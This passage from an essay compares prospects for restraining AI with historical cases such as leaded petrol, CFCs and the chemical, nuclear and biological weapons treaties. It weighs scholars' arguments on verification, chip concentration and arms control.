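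Controlling a few producers can therefore contain a hazard with millions of users, but only if those users need regular supplies. A driver needs more petrol every week. Someone who has downloaded an AI model needs nothing more from the company that trained it, so controlling that company no longer controls how the model is used. Running the model still requires chips, though, and operators of large data centres replace theirs every few years. In this respect, chipmakers are more like the makers of lead additives than AI developers are.

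A risk is also easier to contain if the producers can sell a substitute. Solomon told Drollette that chemical companies always expected to make the replacements for CFCs, but that a company that owns a mountain full of coal is not going to build solar panels. A company whose whole business is general-purpose AI looks more like the coal company, although it might be able to sell narrower systems.

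Having few parties makes an agreement easier to reach but doesn't make them want one. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, fewer than the number of companies that made CFCs, and they have not disarmed. The small number helped when both sides wanted limits. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had complicated rules of a kind that often fail, but only two parties had to accept them, and the rules applied in peacetime. A few rich producers can also fight regulation harder than many poor ones, as Ethyl did for half a century.

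### Substitutes and military value

Chemical and nuclear weapons are useful to compare because governments have destroyed their declared chemical stockpiles but kept nuclear weapons, even though the two have much in common. Both kill indiscriminately, both come from industries that also have peaceful uses, and both have international inspectors.

Scharre and Lamberth use chemical and nuclear weapons to explain a pattern they find in attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties on landmines. Arms control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible. Its desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. Its feasibility depends on whether governments can state clearly what they forbid, obey the rule in practice, check on each other, and get enough countries to join. Governments have been more willing to give up gas than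 nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons seem more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so useful.

Their review builds on earlier lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who likewise put a weapon's effectiveness at or near the top. But all of these scholars judged a weapon's usefulness already knowing whether it had been abandoned, and an abandoned weapon tends to look less useful afterwards. Armies spent heavily on gas between 1915 and 1945, and many of their officers would have scored it higher than historians do now.

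Governments have also brought some useful weapons under control. They have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and the ban has held so far. Scharre and Lamberth think it helped that armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. These serve much of the same purpose on the battlefield, so they are a substitute for blinding lasers, as roll-on deodorant was for CFC sprays.

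Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. Armies broke binding treaties on gas and bombing, while exporters have followed informal arrangements such as the Australia Group's controls on weapons ingredients. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. This suggests that a treaty is useful mainly because it defines what is banned, and that each side complies because it fears the other will retaliate.

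The civilian hazards fit the same explanation. Users gave up leaded petrol and CFCs because they lost little by doing so, and they have been much slower to give up fossil fuels. But the availability of substitutes does not explain the timing, since drivers could have used alcohol blends in 1925.

Dasdan rates AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on eight points: strategic value, separability of civilian from military use, verification, reputation, barriers to entry, substitutes, time to respond, and overlap between economic and military motives. Three of these (strategic value, separability and overlapping motives) largely restate the fact that AI is useful to both companies and armies. He also calls the barriers to entry low, although he estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

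The comparison includes only weapons, so it leaves out cases in which governments removed a profitable product from ordinary commerce. They phased out leaded petrol even though it made its manufacturers a great deal of money. AI still scores poorly on substitutes, but leaded petrol shows that economic value alone does not make a hazard uncontrollable.

Dasdan argues that a government caught with nerve gas is disgraced, while one that leads in AI gains prestige, so holding back can look like weakness. This could change. Scharre and Lamberth note that weapons can acquire a stigma over time, and gas was an ordinary part of major armies' arsenals a century ago.

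Dasdan also cites as evidence the war in Ukraine, where both armies went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks about new weapons. The war shows how fast armies adopt weapons that work, but it is a poor test of arms control because no treaty limited those drones.

### Telling dangerous uses from harmless ones

Armies had alternatives to both chemical and biological weapons, and governments banned ownership of both, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. The United States objected to biological inspections because military uses of biology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology is closely integrated with ordinary industry.

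The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tested these two features on a much larger set of cases in *Dual Use Deception*. They listed every technology that states have used in modern times as a weapon or to carry weapons, from early firearms to drones. There were 24, and because some changed character over the years, they studied 29 episodes. For each episode, they judged how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and businesses used the technology. Then they examined treaties, failed negotiations and declassified documents to see what had hindered agreement.

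| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, both with agreements | 16 episodes, many with agreements, which countries checked from a distance or through limited inspections |
| Military use is hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, with agreements on chemical, nuclear and early biological weapons | 5 episodes, with one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

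They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". An agreement there needs close inspection to catch cheating, but that inspection exposes too many other secrets. This trade-off wrecked several nuclear negotiations.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another while the rival governments stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

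Satellite technology, by contrast, became harder to control over time. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell fairly easily what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses both relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Changes in relations between the superpowers might explain some of this, but not all of it, because the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere.

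Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think controls on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". There are two reasons to be less certain. First, the forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. They excluded any technology that is only a component of a weapon, such as a microprocessor, or that merely improves other weapons, and AI is usually that kind of technology. Second, they say that including these technologies would have made their theory look stronger, since no agreements limit them, but that governments had little reason to want such agreements. Governments would have a reason if they came to fear AI itself.

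How hard inspection is also depends on what an agreement forbids. Inspectors have to separate military from civilian use only if the rules allow one and ban the other. A limit on the size of every training run, whoever ordered it, would avoid that question. The ozone treaty similarly capped CFCs whether they went into a hospital refrigerator or a missile factory's cleaning tank. However, a limit on all training runs would restrict a great deal of harmless work, and inspectors would still see sensitive things inside the data centres.

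For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour, such as a ban on certain attacks, instead of limits on what countries may own. Other countries can see an attack without inspecting anyone's computers. They admit that the response comes after the damage, which is much less tolerable when the harm can't be reversed.

### Visible harm, blame and delay

In the interview with Drollette, Solomon attributes success against smog, lead and ozone loss to three conditions. People felt the problem was personal, they could perceive it, and they believed in a practical solution. In the case of ozone, skin cancer was a personal threat, people could understand the satellite pictures without statistics, and switching to stick deodorant was no great sacrifice.

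Solomon's three conditions explain the speed of action quite well. Leaded petrol had a practical solution from the start, but almost nobody could perceive the harm until scientists measured lead in blood and teeth. The conditions explain final outcomes less well. Few dangers are as perceptible as nuclear weapons, yet they survived because there was no practical way to do without them. People can also act before harm is perceptible, as Americans did when they began to give up CFC sprays on the evidence of a forecast alone. Solomon also chose problems that ended well, so testing whether the three conditions make the difference would require looking for them among the failures too.

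Some of the harms that people fear from AI meet her test better than others. A worker who loses a job or a patient whose hospital is hacked feels the harm personally, but most people know loss of control over a future system only as a prediction by experts. An accident could change that quickly, though if it were bad enough, the change would come too late to help.

AI Impacts looked at restraint from another direction. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies that people held back although the benefits seemed enormous.

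| Technology | What it seemed to offer | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper air | $1–10 trillion a year in avoided warming, for $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and campaigners who opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives in some countries | Bans, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive to build |
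| Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose | Covid vaccines more than a month sooner | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

None of these cases needed a treaty. AI Impacts concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Officials also have more reason to refuse than to approve, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong and hardly ever for refusing something good. Restraint can then lead to more restraint. Until around 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Opposition and regulation then slowed construction, so companies gained less of the experience that had been lowering costs.

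The main doubt, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether any one company or government could have collected the benefits, which were huge for society. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI companies and their investors expect to profit, so they are more tempted. Norms in a small scientific field can also break down suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

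Containing a technology can be a mistake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, and an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A country that blocked nuclear power and burned coal instead may have contained the smaller danger. Anyone who wants to restrict AI should likewise consider what the restriction would prevent people from doing.

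The same article builds on a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's dangers to regulate it well. Later the dangers are clear, but by then too many people depend on the technology or profit from it. Leaded petrol is close to a textbook example. The dilemma applied only partly to CFCs because Molina and Rowland could predict the damage from known chemistry, years before anyone observed it.

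According to the article, a new product is easier to regulate if it does harm in a familiar way. That offers some hope for regulating the misuse of AI in, say, fraud or hacking, where police and security engineers already understand the damage, but little for regulating loss of control, which has no comparable history. The article also counts AI among the technologies whose names cover so many activities that a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones.

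### Two readings of AI's row

People who think restraint is feasible point to the entries for data centres and leading producers. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. Lamberth and Scharre, who favour agreements on particular military uses, suggest three ways to check them: intrusive inspections, rules about features that outsiders can see (such as a weapon's size or payload), and limits on computing hardware. On this view, AI today partly resembles both the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, which had few producers, and nuclear programmes, whose plants are large and conspicuous. The opportunity for restraint will shrink as training gets cheaper.

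*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI adds so much to a country's power that no ambitious government will give it up. Dodge and Hochberg say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while China's leaders would sign it and ignore it at home, so it would bind only those who comply honestly. In their view, inspectors could not catch violations, because the same model can write a legal brief, plan an email fraud and help to design a protein without anything changing in the building where it runs. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and expertise. The article is advocacy, and according to its own note, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI.

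History gives some support to the view that treaties bind only the countries that intend to keep them. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and built up the largest secret programme ever discovered, while the United States had stopped its own. But that treaty had no inspectors. The ozone treaty also restrained countries that cheated, because scientists could detect violations by measuring the air, and China stopped most of them within about two years of the first published evidence. It is an open question which of these treaties an AI agreement would resemble.

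Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its forces after the First World War. Other governments knew about the violations and chose not to act, so better inspection would not have solved the problem. An AI agreement would need both a way to detect violations and governments willing to penalise them.

Their proposal depends on some of the tracking that they think a treaty could never achieve. They write that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want strict controls on every advanced chip, including those already sold. Denying chips to a rival is in one way easier than verifying a treaty, because nobody has to enter the rival's data centres, but it still requires knowing where the chips go. They concede that current enforcement has gaps, and cite a Reuters review that found at least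 eleven Chinese organisations trying to rent restricted chips through cloud services.

Both camps therefore rely on the concentration of chip production, and both expect it to be temporary. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the advantage will last five to ten years. They would use that time to try to stay ahead, while the other camp would try to negotiate. It would be hard to do both, because refusing a country chips gives it a strong reason to build its own industry, and production would then no longer be limited to a few producers.

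The pessimists are probably right, judging by the weapons cases, that governments won't accept a general halt to AI, because they would have to give up something they value highly and cannot replace. The case against narrow rules is much weaker. Governments have often accepted limits on one use of a technology while keeping the rest, as they did when they banned chemical weapons and blinding laser weapons.

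### How much a handful of cases can show

Even if each of the table's eight features were either present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and five historical cases cover at most five of those. Comparing pairs, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, helps to isolate a cause, but no two hazards differ in only one respect. Chemical weapons were less useful than nuclear ones, but also easier to defend against and cheaper to make.

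Several causes also usually acted together within each case. Leaded petrol declined after better evidence, a new clean-air law and the catalytic converter all arrived within a few years of each other, so we can't test what would have happened without the converter.

The five cases are also famous, and people remember technologies that caused disasters or inspired treaties. Matthijs Maas has tried to recover some of the less famous cases in a list of about 160 possible examples of restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft. Soviet officials cancelled an early national computer network.

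Including forgotten cases can considerably change how common restraint appears to be. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Only ten countries, including South Africa, are known to have built their own bomb, so roughly 70% of those programmes ended without one. Restraint therefore looks like the usual result, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the failure to disarm among the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today.

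Maas thinks people also underestimate restraint because, once a government drops a technology, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. Some abandoned projects left no public record. But a long list of abandoned or delayed technologies can also overstate restraint. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but not building it took little restraint because it had almost no conceivable target. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Their mistake delayed the technology, but nobody had decided it was too dangerous.

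Maas is cautious about what his cases imply for AI. Countries found it easier to hold back when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. Those conditions are weaker or missing for AI, which already earns money at every stage and has many developers.

Researchers can rate the same technology differently without disagreeing about the facts. Dasdan rates nuclear technology as separable into civilian and military uses because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Vaynman and Volpe rate those uses as hard to distinguish because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. Both descriptions are accurate, but Dasdan's rating takes inspections into account and Vaynman and Volpe's does not.

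Any such table also unfairly favours the older hazards over AI, because their rows are written with hindsight. In 1980 DuPont had just stopped looking for CFC replacements, on the grounds that nobody would buy them. A careful analyst that year would have written "too expensive" under substitutes, "none measured" under visible harm and "no treaty" under outcome. Seven years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. An analyst scoring biological weapons in 1975 would have recorded a new treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to write, without knowing about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

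The cases also influenced one another. Scharre and Lamberth point out that successful agreements make later ones more likely: old taboos on poison prepared the way for bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the 1997 landmine treaty did the same for the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. Negotiators also learn from failures. Those who drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention had watched the biological treaty operate for years without inspectors, and they wrote inspections into theirs.
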